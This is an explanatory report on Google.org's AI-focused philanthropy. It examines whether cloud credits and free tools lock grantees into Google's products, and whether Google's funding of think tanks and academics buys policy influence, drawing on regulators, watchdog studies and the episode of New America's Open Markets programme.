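# Google.org's AI Philanthropy and Google's Corporate Interests: Criticisms and Defences

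## What Google.org is and how Google's giving is organised

Google.org is Google's philanthropic arm. It gives money to nonprofits, universities and other institutions, supplies them with Google products free or at a discount, and lends them Google staff. Since 2018 it has put a growing share of this effort into artificial intelligence (AI). It trains people to use AI, pays charities and scientists to build with it, and funds research on its effects.

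Critics argue that the giving builds demand for Google's own products, buys goodwill among the researchers and think tanks who shape AI policy, and repairs the company's reputation. Google and its defenders reply that the grants are independent, and that a technology company can do good with its engineers and software that an ordinary grant-maker can't. Campaign for Accountability, a Washington watchdog group, is a recurring critic in the dispute. In April 2016 it launched the Google Transparency Project to examine the company's influence on government (Campaign for Accountability, 2016). The project received funding from Google's rival Oracle, Roberts (2016) reported in *Fortune*. It has since widened to the other large platforms and now publishes as the Tech Transparency Project, according to its *About Us* page.

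### Legal form

The commitment behind Google.org dates from 2004, when Google first sold shares to the public. In a letter filed with the offering, the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, pledged employee time and "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form". They hoped the resulting institution would one day have a greater effect on the world than Google itself. Larry Brilliant, who led Google.org in its early years, credited the idea to the software company Salesforce in a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme. He added that a company can't easily make such a promise once it is public, because the money then belongs to the shareholders. Google's investors could read the pledge before they bought shares in the offering.

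Google first set up a conventional nonprofit, the Google Foundation, and gave it $90 million. Then it changed course. Search Engine Watch's *No More Google Foundation Funding For "Foreseeable Future," Says Google* quotes a spokesman explaining that the 1% would pay for both the foundation and other work, all under the name Google.org. That other work was a unit of the business, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Blending Business and Charity* (2006) described it, and had no separate legal existence.

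The foundation no longer exists, so Google.org grants now come from Google itself. In Inside Philanthropy's *For-Profit Philanthropy Is Eroding the Legal Foundations of Charitable Giving*, the law professors Dana Brakman Reiser and Steven Dean name Google among the companies that dismantled their corporate foundations and took their philanthropy entirely in-house. PremierAlts' *Google Foundation*, an undated entry in a company database, also lists the foundation as dissolved, though the year is unclear.

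Brakman Reiser (2009) argues in *For-Profit Philanthropy* that Google gave up a charity's tax advantages because its plans did not fit within nonprofit law. In exchange for its tax exemption, a private foundation in the United States accepts strict limits on its political activity, its investments and its dealings with the donor's business. It must also distribute 5% of its assets each year and disclose a good deal about its donors and grants, and the donor can never take the money back.

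None of these rules applies to a division of a company. Brilliant said that Google.org could "play the entire keyboard", meaning it could start companies, lobby and make a profit as well as give money away. He also wrote in a post (Google, 2009) that it could invest in for-profit companies, advocate policies and draw on Google's own employees and technology. The freedom to work closely with the parent company matters most for this dispute. A foundation has to keep some distance from its donor's business, but Google.org does not have to because it is part of that business.

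Google.org's structure has a real but modest tax cost. Edge's *Philanthropy Google's Way*, a reprint of a 2006 New York Times article, noted that Google would owe tax if it sold shares at a profit or used corporate earnings to finance Google.org, and that any profitable venture would owe tax too. But Brakman Reiser and Dean point out that a company can deduct charitable contributions whether or not they pass through a foundation, and can deduct public relations expenses even more easily.

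Outsiders lose access to the accounts and any guarantee that the money will stay in philanthropy. Google.org's tax forms remain private within its parent's filings, and it does not have to publish a Form 990, the annual return in which US nonprofits report their finances. Marcus Owens, a lawyer who had run the exempt organisations division of the US tax authority, warned in an extract carried by TaxProf Blog that the money was "at the beck and call of the board of directors and shareholders". Brakman Reiser (2011) observed in *Charity Law's Essentials* that any profit from an investment would go to Google and could in theory reach shareholders. Google.org's leaders insisted that they would reinvest any such gain in philanthropy, but no law required them to.

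Defenders at the time thought publicity would restrain Google where the law did not. Carol Cone, a consultant on corporate giving, told the Chronicle that Google's leaders would be "crucified" if they dipped into the fund. The recession partly tested this view. In February 2009, Google publicly restated the 1% commitment. In the same announcement, it moved Google.org closer to the company's own engineering work, saying that projects built on Google's technology had achieved the most. Its giving therefore shifted towards the company's strengths. Google did not openly take money from the fund, though the restated pledge does not show how much it spent.

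Brakman Reiser does not defend every rule that Google avoided. She regards the limits on charities' commercial and political activity as a clumsy proxy for what matters, and would relax or remove them. She considers two other requirements essential: a charity must serve people other than those who control it, and a group must govern it, so that no single person decides what its mission means. On her argument, the problem with Google.org is that nothing in its legal form obliges Google to put anyone else's interests first, not that it is free to lobby or invest.

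### Four channels of money

Google provides money and goods to outside groups through at least four routes, which both sides of the dispute often conflate. The routes differ in who makes the decisions and how much the public can see.

Google.org's cash grants are the most visible part of Google's giving. Google.org's staff design the programmes and choose the recipients, often after an open call. They work under a global head, Maggie Johnson, who is also a Google vice president. Google announces the grants on its blog, usually with the programme's total and a list of winners, and it published its first impact report in 2025. These disclosures are voluntary, so Google picks the categories and the timing, whereas a foundation would have to file a standard return every year.

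Product donations are Google products and services given free or at a discount and counted at a monetary value. They include advertising on Google's search pages, the Workspace office software, and AI tools such as the chatbot Gemini. More than 300,000 nonprofits use products through Google for Nonprofits. Some grant winners also receive cloud credits, which are prepaid allowances they can spend only on Google's computing services. Google sets both the terms of these offers and the value it reports for them, which matters a good deal when interpreting the totals.

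The line between philanthropy and corporate funding is less clear for academic research grants. Google has long funded university scientists whose work is related to its own, and it now presents much of this funding as philanthropy. Google.org's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) claims more than 16,000 research awards to over 1,700 universities and research institutions in 99 countries. In November 2026, *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows* (Yeh, 2026) announced $13 million in Google.org money for 148 doctoral researchers, under the labels of both Google.org and Google Research, the company's own laboratory. When Google.org committed $40 million to academic research on responsible AI in 2024, Google said that its researchers would collaborate with the recipients on much of the work. A critic could call this a recruitment and research budget labelled as charity, while a defender could reply that doctoral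 students need funding whatever it is called.

Policy-team contributions are payments to outside groups from a different part of the company, the government affairs staff, whose job is to put Google's case to lawmakers. Google's *Transparency* page sets out the chain of command for the United States: Karan Bhatia, the global head of government affairs, works with Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, who reports to the chief executive. A committee of independent directors reviews the company's political spending and lobbying.

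Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* lists the more than 300 politically engaged groups that receive the most substantial contributions from this team, but gives no amounts or purposes. Most are groups such as chambers of commerce and industry lobbies. The list also includes think tanks from across the political range, such as the Brookings Institution, the Cato Institute, the Center for American Progress and the American Enterprise Institute, and universities such as Georgetown, Columbia and New York University. Two of the groups, the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum, work on AI itself. Google states that it respects these groups' freedom to set their own agendas and that sponsoring a group does not mean endorsing its positions. It also forbids trade associations and other tax-exempt groups to use its payments for political expenditures, and reserves the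 right to cut off any that do.

This distinction matters to the argument over influence. A think tank's presence on the policy team's list is evidence about Google's government affairs budget, not about Google.org. Likewise, a careful selection process at Google.org does not answer a complaint about the policy team. However, the two teams have separate budgets and reporting lines but belong to the same legal entity, and a recipient may not much care which one sent the money.

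### How much Google gives

Google said in a 2024 statement that it had donated more than $18 billion in products since Google.org's founding, and that Google.org and Google employees had together given nearly $6 billion in cash over "the last 10 years alone". These totals cover different periods, so their sum means very little.

*Impact Report 2025* again lists $18 billion in products and nearly $6 billion in funding, but now dates both from 2004. Either Google gave too little cash in its first decade to change the rounded total, or one of the two descriptions is imprecise. The safest reading is that Google has given about $6 billion in cash since 2004, most of it recently, and that donated products make up roughly three-quarters of the combined value.

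The cash figure also includes employees' own donations, which makes it a poor check on the 1% pledge. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Two Decades In, Google.org Reimagines Its Role in the A.I. Era* (2024) compared it with the 2023 profit of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was nearly $74 billion. One per cent of that profit would be about $740 million, while cash giving averaged about $600 million a year over the decade. But profits were smaller in earlier years, and the pledge also covers equity and staff time, so the comparison doesn't show whether Google kept its pledge. The phrase "in some form" also allows Google to count donated products, which would make the pledge far easier to keep.

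### The turn to AI

Google.org's early causes ranged from clean energy to criminal justice. Its first large AI programme, the AI Impact Challenge, drew 2,602 applications from 119 countries, and Google reported that 40% came from organisations with no previous AI experience. The 20 winners received a share of the funding, plus cloud credits and consulting from Google's cloud business.

By 2024 AI had become central to Google.org's giving. Johnson told the Chronicle that the new priorities were meant to focus the giving and "align it with what's important for the company". The remark gives critics direct evidence that Google weighs its own priorities when it chooses causes, but it doesn't show whether recipients or the public lose out as a result. Google had announced a similar alignment in 2009, and a company may sensibly give where it has the most skill.

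| Programme | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impact Challenge | 2018–19 | $25 million to 20 organisations |
| Digital Futures Fund, for think tanks and universities studying AI's effects and AI policy | 2023 | $20 million at launch |
| Generative AI accelerator, first round | 2024 | $20 million programme for 21 nonprofits |
| Generative AI accelerator, second round | Announced 2024 | $30 million |
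| AI Opportunity Fund, for training in AI skills | From 2024 | $75 million for the United States; $120 million for the global fund |
| Impact Challenge: AI for Government Innovation | 2026 | $30 million |
| Impact Challenge: AI for Science | October 2026 | $36 million to 17 organisations |

The science awards, announced in *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs* (Johnson, 2026), pay for work on climate and health problems. The AI Opportunity Fund pays for teaching, including Google's own AI Essentials course. Google has directed $10 million of the fund to groups that train staff at American nonprofits.

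This affects any estimate of how far Google.org has turned towards AI. Google counted $200 million for projects that apply AI to social problems over the five years to 2024, and more than $265 million by the 2025 report. The $200 million is only about 7% of five years' cash giving at the average of about $600 million a year. The share looks much larger when the training money is included, and the Opportunity Fund alone is larger than any other programme in the table.

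Several of the programmes supply more than money. Nonprofits in the first accelerator received unpaid help from Google staff alongside their funding. According to *Meet the Google.org Impact Challenge*, recipients of the government-innovation awards work with Google's AI experts for several months to bring their projects into use.

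## Do free tools, cloud credits and staff build demand for Google's products?

Google.org often adds cloud credits, training and engineers' time to its cash awards, and critics suspect that these extras win Google customers. Some fear that grantees will become tied to Google's cloud. Others think the giving enlarges the overall AI market, from which Google profits whether or not a particular charity uses its products.

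### How a credit could create a customer

Suppose a charity wins an award to build a flood-warning service, and Google adds cloud credits. Under the terms of Google Cloud's credits programme, the credits have no cash value, and the charity can't sell or transfer them. Since they work only on Google's platform, the charity has a good reason to build there, even if it would have chosen another supplier with its own money.

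Next, the charity writes its software. Basic cloud services such as storage and processing are fairly similar across suppliers. Managed databases and AI tools differ more, but they also save a small team the most work, so the charity is likely to use them. France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, noted in its *Summary of Opinion 23-A-08 of 29 June 2023* that a customer that changes database service has to rewrite the part of its application that uses the database.

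The charity's staff learn Google's tools from Google's engineers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked large cloud customers what determines their choice of supplier. In the CMA's *Appendix B*, one customer reported that training employees to work across several clouds greatly reduces productivity. Another gave the issue the lowest possible rating, because it could match its staff's skills to whichever platform it chose. A charity with two developers would probably find that harder.

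The credits end when the charity has spent them or after 12 months, whichever comes first, unless Google sets a different period. By then the charity has a working service, people who rely on it and a monthly bill. To switch providers, it would have to rewrite code, retrain staff and perhaps pay egress fees, which are charges for moving data out of a cloud. If the move cost $60,000 and a rival would save the charity $10,000 a year, it would take six years to recover the expense. Most charities would stay. Economists call this lock-in, which means that leaving costs so much that a customer stays even when a rival is better or cheaper.

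This is the critics' strongest case because it doesn't depend on Google acting in bad faith or imposing a restrictive contract. Even if Google leaves every grantee free to choose, the credits make its products much cheaper when the choice matters most.

### What competition authorities have found

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in its *Summary of final decision* (2025) that fewer than 1% of customers in the British cloud market switch provider each year. It concluded that technical and commercial barriers lock customers into their first choice. Some customers presumably stay because they are satisfied, so the 1% figure doesn't measure lock-in by itself, but the CMA also found that many think switching or using several clouds is not worthwhile.

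The CMA was much less worried about credits. It accepted that they could hurt smaller suppliers that can't match them, but found that they were not harming competition "at present". It warned that this could change if credits grew in value or scope. Google held 5–10% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure, compared with 30–40% each for Amazon and Microsoft, and the CMA recommended further investigation of only those two.

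Google can fairly cite this decision, but the CMA examined whether credits stop other suppliers from competing, which is not the question critics of philanthropy ask. Even if rivals can still compete, credits could leave an individual charity with a bill it can't easily escape.

The Autorité de la concurrence was more critical. It distinguished small trial credits, which range from a few dozen euros to about a thousand and usually last no more than three months, from support programmes worth hundreds of thousands of euros that can last for years. It agreed that credits are useful, especially to start-ups that would otherwise face large investments, but doubted that every supplier could afford to offer the large programmes. It also saw a risk of lock-in, because customers spend heavily on building for one supplier's cloud and would have to pay again to move. It added that the harm could be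 greater because the programmes mainly target customers with high growth potential. Google.org's larger credit awards are similar in size to these support programmes, but may not last as long.

French legislators later restricted the practice. Suppliers may grant credits to businesses for at most a year and may not demand exclusivity in return, according to a summary by the law firm Fieldfisher. The limit needs a decree to take effect, which the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, listed as still awaited, with publication planned for November 2024. Google Cloud's default of 12 months would fit within the limit.

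Google's competitors want regulators to go further. OVHcloud, a French cloud company, urged the CMA to tackle the effects of credits, and CISPE (2025), a trade body for European cloud companies, objected that the CMA had excluded Google from further scrutiny. Both have a commercial interest in the outcome, but suppliers that must match the credits are also well placed to know how hard that is.

Leaving a cloud provider is also getting easier. The CMA reported in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) that Amazon and Microsoft would drop egress fees for British customers who switch, though Google was not a party to these commitments. The CMA also expected AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work, "at least to a degree". If agents can rewrite a small charity's database code in an afternoon, one of the largest obstacles to switching in the flood-warning example mostly disappears,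 but the charity would still face retraining and disruption.

The two regulators and the academic critics discussed below did not follow Google.org's grantees after their credits ran out. Nobody in this dispute has shown what share of grantees became paying customers but would have preferred to leave, which is the figure that would settle the narrow charge.

### The case for giving what a company makes

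Defenders first argue that nonprofits need the help. Many can't afford engineers, and a cash grant doesn't help much if nobody on the staff knows what to buy with it. Even Keosha Varela, a sceptic, wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2026 that arguably no group needs free AI tools and expert staff more than nonprofits do, particularly after cuts to American foreign aid. Rethink Ireland, a grant-maker whose *AI for Good Fund* Google.org supports, asked Irish nonprofits what kept them from adopting AI. They most often named a lack of knowledge and a shortage of training courses.

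The best-known intellectual defence is "The Competitive Advantage of Corporate Philanthropy" (*Harvard Business Review*, 2002), by the business scholars Michael Porter and Mark Kramer. They argued that a company should give where a social benefit overlaps with its business interest, because there it has skills and assets that other donors lack. One of their main examples was Cisco, a network equipment maker whose academy taught students to manage computer networks. The training gave students a marketable skill and increased the number of people who could run Cisco's equipment.

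On Porter and Kramer's view, extra demand for Google's products is not objectionable in itself, and may even be a reason to expect the giving to last. This is a good answer to anyone who objects simply because Google benefits, but it is weaker against the fear that grantees will be locked in to Google's products. The argument depends on a real benefit to society, and a grantee that later overpays for cloud services loses some of what it gained.

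Varela shares that fear. She compares AI gifts to the donor databases that many nonprofits find costly and ill-fitting but can't afford to replace, and names Google.org's accelerator among the programmes that nonprofits should examine carefully. She advises staff to decide, before accepting a gift from a single supplier, how they would switch and what they would do when the free tools and staff are gone. Because AI companies gain knowledge and data from working with nonprofits, she suggests that nonprofits bargain for more in return, including shares in the companies. Her article identifies risks but doesn't report any nonprofit that Google.org's support has left unable to switch to another supplier.

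### What the grant terms require

Google.org's rules contradict the simplest version of the charge. In the FAQ for the 2026 *Google.org Impact Challenge* on government innovation, Google says applicants don't have to use its products to win, and it tells applicants to the science *Google.org Impact Challenge* the same thing. The application terms for the 2025 *Google.org Accelerator* were stricter, requiring every applicant to warrant that it had not agreed to do business with Google as a condition of support.

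Google does impose such a condition outside Google.org. Its *Terms & Conditions* require students who enter the Solution Challenge, a developer contest, to build with at least one Google product. The company therefore distinguishes, at least in its written terms, between promoting its developer tools and making charitable grants.

Google encourages applicants to use its products but doesn't require it. It tells government-innovation applicants that its products are optional, then immediately describes three of them and asks applicants to consider using them where they fit. One is Gemini Enterprise, a platform for building AI agents. Applicants can't know whether the judges will prefer projects that use these products. Google also tells scientists that its free expert help "may be most relevant" to projects on Google Cloud. A team that builds on Amazon's cloud can still receive the cash, but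 Google's engineers may be less useful to it.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits in *Supporting Communities* (2026). The grants are unrestricted, and the foundation called the fund "product-agnostic", meaning that grantees may choose any tool or none. Google.org doesn't require grantees to use Google's products either, but it pays for a specific AI project and adds Google's credits, coaches and training.

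| Programme | Cash per recipient | Must recipients use the funder's products? | Cloud credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google.org, government innovation (2026) | $1 million to more than $3 million | No, but Google suggests some by name | Up to $200,000 |
| Google.org, science (2026) | $500,000 to more than $3 million | No, but expert help may suit Google Cloud projects best | Available, with no stated maximum |
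| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund (2026) | About $307,000 on average | No | None announced |

Credits make up a small part of the government awards. The maximum credit of $200,000 is a sixth of the package when the cash grant is $1 million, and about 6% when it is $3 million. Grantees can spend their cash over 36 months, so many will still have grant money when a 12-month credit lapses. That protects them from a sudden bill, but it also means some of Google's cash could return to Google as payment for cloud services.

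Google's defenders put more weight on who owns the results. Google.org generally requires grantees to release whatever they create with its money under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone use and adapt it for free. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions* sets out the terms for a research call that Google.org funds jointly with three other organisations. Recipients of Google.org's money must publish their code within three months of writing it and may not file patents on the work. Applicants can decline Google.org's money and still compete for the other funders' grants.

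These terms benefit the public and stop Google from taking exclusive control of what its grantees invent, but they do little about lock-in. A program can be entirely open source and still depend on Google's database service or Gemini, so anyone who copies it will need a Google account or an engineer to replace those parts. The charity that wrote the program could already read its own code, so the licence hardly makes it easier for the charity to leave Google. Requiring grantees to design software that can run on several clouds, or funding the work of moving it, would address the problem more directly.

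### What a donated credit costs Google

Donated products can cost Google much less than the value it reports for them. For example, a charity that receives $1 million in cash and the full $200,000 in cloud credits from the government programme gets a package with a face value of $1.2 million.

Google doesn't publish what it costs to supply $200,000 of cloud services, so any estimate needs an assumption. If electricity, equipment and support come to 30% of the listed price, credits for that amount cost Google $60,000. If the charity uses only half of them, the cost falls to $30,000. But if Google is short of AI chips and could have sold the same computing time to someone else, it gives up as much as $200,000 in sales. The same entry in a giving report could therefore represent a $30,000 cost or up to $200,000 in lost sales.

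The same assumption allows a rough test of whether the credits make sense as a sales promotion. If the charity stays after its credits run out and pays Google $50,000 a year, then with costs at 30%, Google earns $35,000 a year from it. Google would recover the $60,000 in less than two years, so the credits look worthwhile as a promotion.

At that rate, Google would need about 30 years to recover the whole award, including the credits and the $1 million in cash. No sales department would spend that much to win so small a customer, so the cash grants are hard to explain as a way to sell cloud services to the grantees. The charge that Google gives to build demand fits donated products better, and they make up most of the value that Google reports. If they too cost Google 30% of their stated value, the $18 billion in donated products would have cost it $5.4 billion, slightly less than it gave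 in cash. The true proportion surely varies, since an advertisement in a space that nobody wanted to buy costs Google almost nothing.

Governments could be far more valuable customers than charities. Finalists in the government-innovation *Google.org Impact Challenge* must prove that they have a government partner, and Google judges applicants partly on whether that partner will keep using the technology after the support ends. The programme finishes with a day of demonstrations for public officials. A health ministry that adopted a service built on Gemini might spend enough to change the calculation above. Google can correctly answer that a public-service project is useless if no public service adopts it. Google scheduled the first demonstrations for December 2026, so it's too early to know which suppliers the governments will pay.

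### Demand for AI in general

Even a fund that lets grantees choose any supplier can enlarge the market in which Google sells. Academic critics mostly focus on this wider effect. In *Giving by Taking Away*, Magalhães and Couldry (2021) examined 18 "social good" projects and initiatives that Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM ran or supported. From the companies' public documents and patent applications, they concluded that the companies treat social good as something that depends on collecting data, works through prediction and can also be profitable.

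They describe several routes to that profit. The projects make good publicity, some draw people into the company's commercial products, and a few produce patents. Their main Google example is the free software it supplies to schools. New Mexico's attorney general alleged in 2020 that Google had used this software to collect children's personal information and had mined students' emails for advertising. Google called the claims "factually wrong".

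This evidence has limited bearing on Google.org's current grants. It concerns data from school software, not cloud credits, and the patent examples come from IBM and Facebook. The joint research call's ban on patents is evidence against the same pattern at Google. Magalhães and Couldry also acknowledge that they relied on what the companies chose to publish and couldn't check it independently. They show how one project can serve both charity and profit, but they don't estimate how much any company earned.

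Their more persuasive point is about which problems get attention. Facebook built a system to detect posts by people at risk of suicide, and they suggest it could arguably have saved more lives by funding local prevention hotlines. Google.org raises the same question because its government-innovation programme requires generative AI or AI agents at the centre of every proposal. A charity can't win with a cheaper solution that needs no AI, however well it would work. Google might reply that other donors fund hotlines and that it should fund what it understands. That is reasonable for one donor, but less so if technology companies come to supply a large share of a field's funding.

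*AI for social good and the corporate capture of global development* (2024), published in *Information Technology for Development*, extends this criticism to poorer countries. It argues that large technology companies use the language of social good to present political choices about development as technical ones. This, it says, gives the companies a position between citizens' data and the state, and new opportunities for "rent extraction", meaning income from controlling something that others need. Because this claim is about power, sales figures for cloud services could not prove or refute it.

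Ireland's AI for Good Fund brought the argument into public spending, because the Irish government supports it alongside Google.org. Rethink Ireland runs the fund. The Wheel's *AI For Good Fund* (2026), a March notice to Irish nonprofits, described a €1.5 million scheme. The fund had grown to €1.75 million by its launch in April, according to TechCentral.ie's *Rethink Ireland launches €1.75m initiative to transform responsible AI adoption* (2026). Rethink Ireland's *AI For Good Fund*, an earlier page on the scheme, puts the state's share at €750,000, so Google.org's share would be about €1 million if there are no other donors. The state money comes from unclaimed bank accounts. Up to 30 nonprofits will receive a year of training and as much as €15,000 each.

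The Irish news site The Ditch attacked the scheme on environmental grounds in *Government partners with Google and NGO to promote AI for nonprofits* (2026). It contrasted the department's stated support for sustainability with a United Nations University forecast that AI's water use in 2030 will match the needs of 1.3 billion people. The site didn't allege that the fund steers nonprofits towards Google, which would be hard to argue because Rethink Ireland calls the programme "AI agnostic" and its rules let participants use any tool.

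The fund does promote AI itself. Applicants must already have identified a problem they think AI could help solve, and they can spend their grants on subscriptions to AI tools. Google may win some of those subscriptions, but the grants total at most €450,000, so any supplier's direct gain will be tiny. Participants must let Rethink Ireland document their experience publicly, "including setbacks". Those accounts could provide some of the missing evidence on whether nonprofits become dependent on their tools, though the programme doesn't start until June 2027.

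## Does funding think tanks and academics buy influence over policy?

Google.org opened the Digital Futures Fund, its $20 million programme for think tanks and universities, on 11 September 2023. Two days later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, joined other technology leaders at a closed Senate meeting on AI. A fund of this size takes more than a few days to plan, so the dates alone are weak evidence of a connection. But Google put new money into policy research just as Congress was seeking advice, and critics doubt that a company can pay for such advice without shaping it.

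*Launching the Digital Futures Project to support responsible AI* (Gosselink, 2023) named the project's first ten grantees. Seven are think tanks: the Aspen Institute, the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Institute for Security and Technology, and the free-market R Street Institute. The others are the Leadership Conference Education Fund, which works on civil rights, the university research group MIT Work of the Future, and SeedAI, an AI policy nonprofit. Google's *6 nonprofits shaping AI policy* lists six more in Africa, the Middle East and Latin America.

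Another $15 million followed in April 2026, taking the total past $35 million (Johnson, 2026, *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*). That is roughly 2% of Google's average cash giving over the period, though a small think tank could come to depend on its share. The latest grantees include American Compass, the Urban Institute, the Chilean AI centre CENIA and, for a second time, CSIS. They will study work and the economy, innovation and infrastructure, and security and governance.

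Google describes all this work as independent. Gosselink promised to support "independent thinkers representing a range of perspectives", and the grantees partly fit that description, since a civil rights group and a free-market think tank seldom want the same regulation. But Google doesn't state in the announcements how much each grantee receives, whether it sees drafts, or whether grantees must name their funder when they publish.

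A funder can also shape research by choosing the questions. The infrastructure theme includes the question of how much energy "AI leadership" will require, which presupposes that countries should pursue it. The Wilson Center's Latin American project will "suggest policies to promote" the adoption of AI. None of the themes mentions competition between AI companies, though a grantee could raise it under governance. But the Brazilian group VoteLGBT is studying how AI can help identify political violence against LGBT people, which is hard to connect to any of Google's lobbying aims.

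### The dispute over "Google Academics Inc."

The most detailed case that Google buys influence over research predates the fund. In July 2017, Campaign for Accountability's project on Google published a list of 330 papers from 2005 to 2017 that it said the company had "in some way funded". *Google Academics Inc* (Tech Transparency Project, 2017) reports that 54% of the papers had authors whom Google funded directly, and that the rest had authors with ties to institutions it funded. In 65% of the papers, the authors had not disclosed the funding.

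The original edition of the Google Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc* explains how the researchers found the papers. They began with conference proceedings and the CVs of scholars with known ties to Google, then ran three sets of searches on Google Scholar. First, they searched for people on Google's public lists of award winners alongside policy keywords such as "antitrust", and kept papers from after the year of each person's first award. Second, they searched for acknowledgements such as "grant from Google". Third, they looked for other policy papers by scholars who had acknowledged Google once but might not have done so every time. An analyst then checked each paper's authorship, its relevance to Google's policy interests and whether it acknowledged the company's support.

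This method can find examples, but it is a poor way to measure a rate. Searching for acknowledgements finds authors who disclosed their funding, while searching the same people's other work finds papers where they didn't, so the 65% depends partly on how thoroughly the researchers did each search. The published method also includes no score for whether a paper favoured Google, so no figure supports the watchdog's claim that the "overwhelming majority" did.

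The watchdog also misreported one of its own results, in Google's favour. It said that authors failed to disclose direct funding in 26% of cases. In the original edition, 85 of the 179 directly funded papers did not disclose the funding, which is 47%. The watchdog's 26% is those 85 papers as a share of all 329 in that edition. Of the 150 papers with only indirect funding, 131 carried no disclosure, so most of the undisclosed cases involve authors who may never have received anything from Google themselves. Even the 47% is hard to interpret, because a single award could bring all of an author's later policy papers into the count.

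Antitrust was the most common subject, with 113 papers. The number peaked in 2012, while European officials and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, were investigating Google. It spiked again in 2015, when the European Commission filed charges. The watchdog took this as a sign that Google pays for research when regulators threaten it. But academics also write about a case because it is in the news, and the watchdog didn't check whether unfunded papers peaked in the same years.

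The correspondence that the watchdog obtained through public-records requests is better evidence than the counts. In 2011, Google staff offered a grant to Daniel Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, to write about "search neutrality", the principle that a search engine should not favour its owner's products. Crane turned the money down, saying that it "does get in the way of objective academic research" (Vanian, 2017, *Google Reportedly Paid Professors For Favorable Policy Papers*). He wrote a paper against search neutrality anyway and sent Google the draft for comment, so in this case, at least, Google had approached someone who would support its position without payment.

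Michael Carrier of Rutgers Law School accepted $40,000 for research on copyright through a programme that a Google public policy manager oversaw. Two Google employees helped him draft his interview questions. Carrier acknowledged Google's support in the resulting paper, so readers could at least take it into account.

Eric Schmidt, who had led Google for a decade, cited a study by the lawyer David Balto in written answers to Congress in 2011. The following year, a lawyer for Google cited work by the Harvard professor Einer Elhauge in a letter to the FTC's chairman. The watchdog found that Schmidt's answers did not mention Google's payments to Balto, and that the letter did not mention its payments to Elhauge.

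Google's *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research* called the list "highly misleading" because it attributed to Google any work backed by a group that Google had joined or ever given money to. Google said it requires grantees to disclose its funding and pays for particular pieces of research, not for a scholar's later views. It pointed to three academics on the list who had argued against it on antitrust, net neutrality and privacy. The disclosure rule evidently didn't work every time, but Google could fairly put some of the blame on the scholars who didn't disclose their funding.

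Many of the academics objected too. The law professors Bridy and Perzanowski (2017), in *Academics on Google's payroll?*, called the study "deeply flawed" but accepted that it had found "some troubling examples of undisclosed Google funding". They complained that it included unpaid affiliates of research centres, people who had received small summer stipends as students, and staff of law clinics to which courts had directed settlement money from lawsuits against Google.

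The Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update* sets out several corrections the watchdog made within three days. It removed Annemarie Bridy's two papers because her post at a Stanford centre was unpaid. It corrected the entries for Dan Pemstein and Nicolo Zingales, who had disclosed their funding, and dropped a Zingales paper that predated his Google fellowship. It also stopped listing James Losey as a funded author because it had counted a 2014 fellowship as support for a 2011 paper.

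But it kept counting indirect funding, the rule that had caught most of the objectors. It argued that a company could otherwise avoid disclosure by paying the university instead of the professor. It added that a gift to a research centre frees other money for the centre's staff, and that a scholar with past grants may hope for more. These are good reasons to want disclosure of indirect funding, but they don't justify calling a paper "Google-funded" when its author received nothing, even though the database let readers filter such papers out.

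Google also accused the watchdog of hiding its own donors. Oracle, which was fighting Google in court over copyright, had told Roberts that it was one of many contributors, and the watchdog declined to name the others. After the 2017 study, an Oracle spokesperson told Vanian that the company had "absolutely nothing to do with this report". Both statements can be true, since a donor can fund a project without commissioning everything it publishes. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups, names other funders, including the Open Society Foundations, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and David Magerman. Funding from a rival is a reason to check the watchdog's work closely, but it doesn't affect whether the emails are genuine.

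The evidence supports a narrower claim than the headline. Google paid for policy research on disputes in which it had a stake, some authors did not disclose the funding, and Google's representatives sent the work to officials without mentioning the payments. The watchdog did not establish how large the network was or that the money changed anyone's conclusions.

We can also learn little about Google.org from the episode. The papers dealt with topics such as antitrust, privacy, copyright and patents, not AI. Most of the money the watchdog traced came from Google's research awards, policy staff, fellowships and consulting fees, or through outside groups, not from Google.org.

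### New America and the Khanna roundtable

A donor may not need to ask for anything if the recipient is afraid of losing the money. The best-known allegation of this kind concerns New America, a Washington think tank. The Intercept (2017) reported that it had received a total of $21 million from Google and Schmidt's family foundation, but didn't give separate figures. Barry Lynn ran New America's Open Markets programme, which campaigned against monopolies.

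In June 2017, Open Markets published a short statement applauding the European Union for fining Google $2.7 billion. The New York Times reported that Schmidt, by then executive chairman of Google's parent company, complained to New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter. The statement disappeared from the think tank's website for a time. Within days Slaughter told Lynn that his group would have to leave, and in August she dismissed him.

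Slaughter denied that Google had lobbied for this, calling the suggestion "absolutely false" in a statement from New America (2017). She blamed Lynn's "repeated refusal" to meet the think tank's standards of openness and collegiality, and said that Google had long known his programme's views. Fortune (2017) reported that her email to Lynn said the decision was "in no way based on the content" of his work. Farrell's *A liberal think tank has just pushed out an employee* noted that Schmidt also denied that his displeasure had played any part. Lynn wrote back to Slaughter that he had understood from their conversation that Google's reaction was the reason.

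An email Slaughter sent Lynn a year earlier is more revealing than either account of the dismissal. Lynn's programme had organised a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked monopolies, and Slaughter thought he had given too little warning. She told him that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google and asked him to "just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others". A message like that could discourage criticism even if Google had threatened nobody. Still, it was possible to resist the pressure, since Lynn had criticised monopolies from inside New America for years while it took Google's money.

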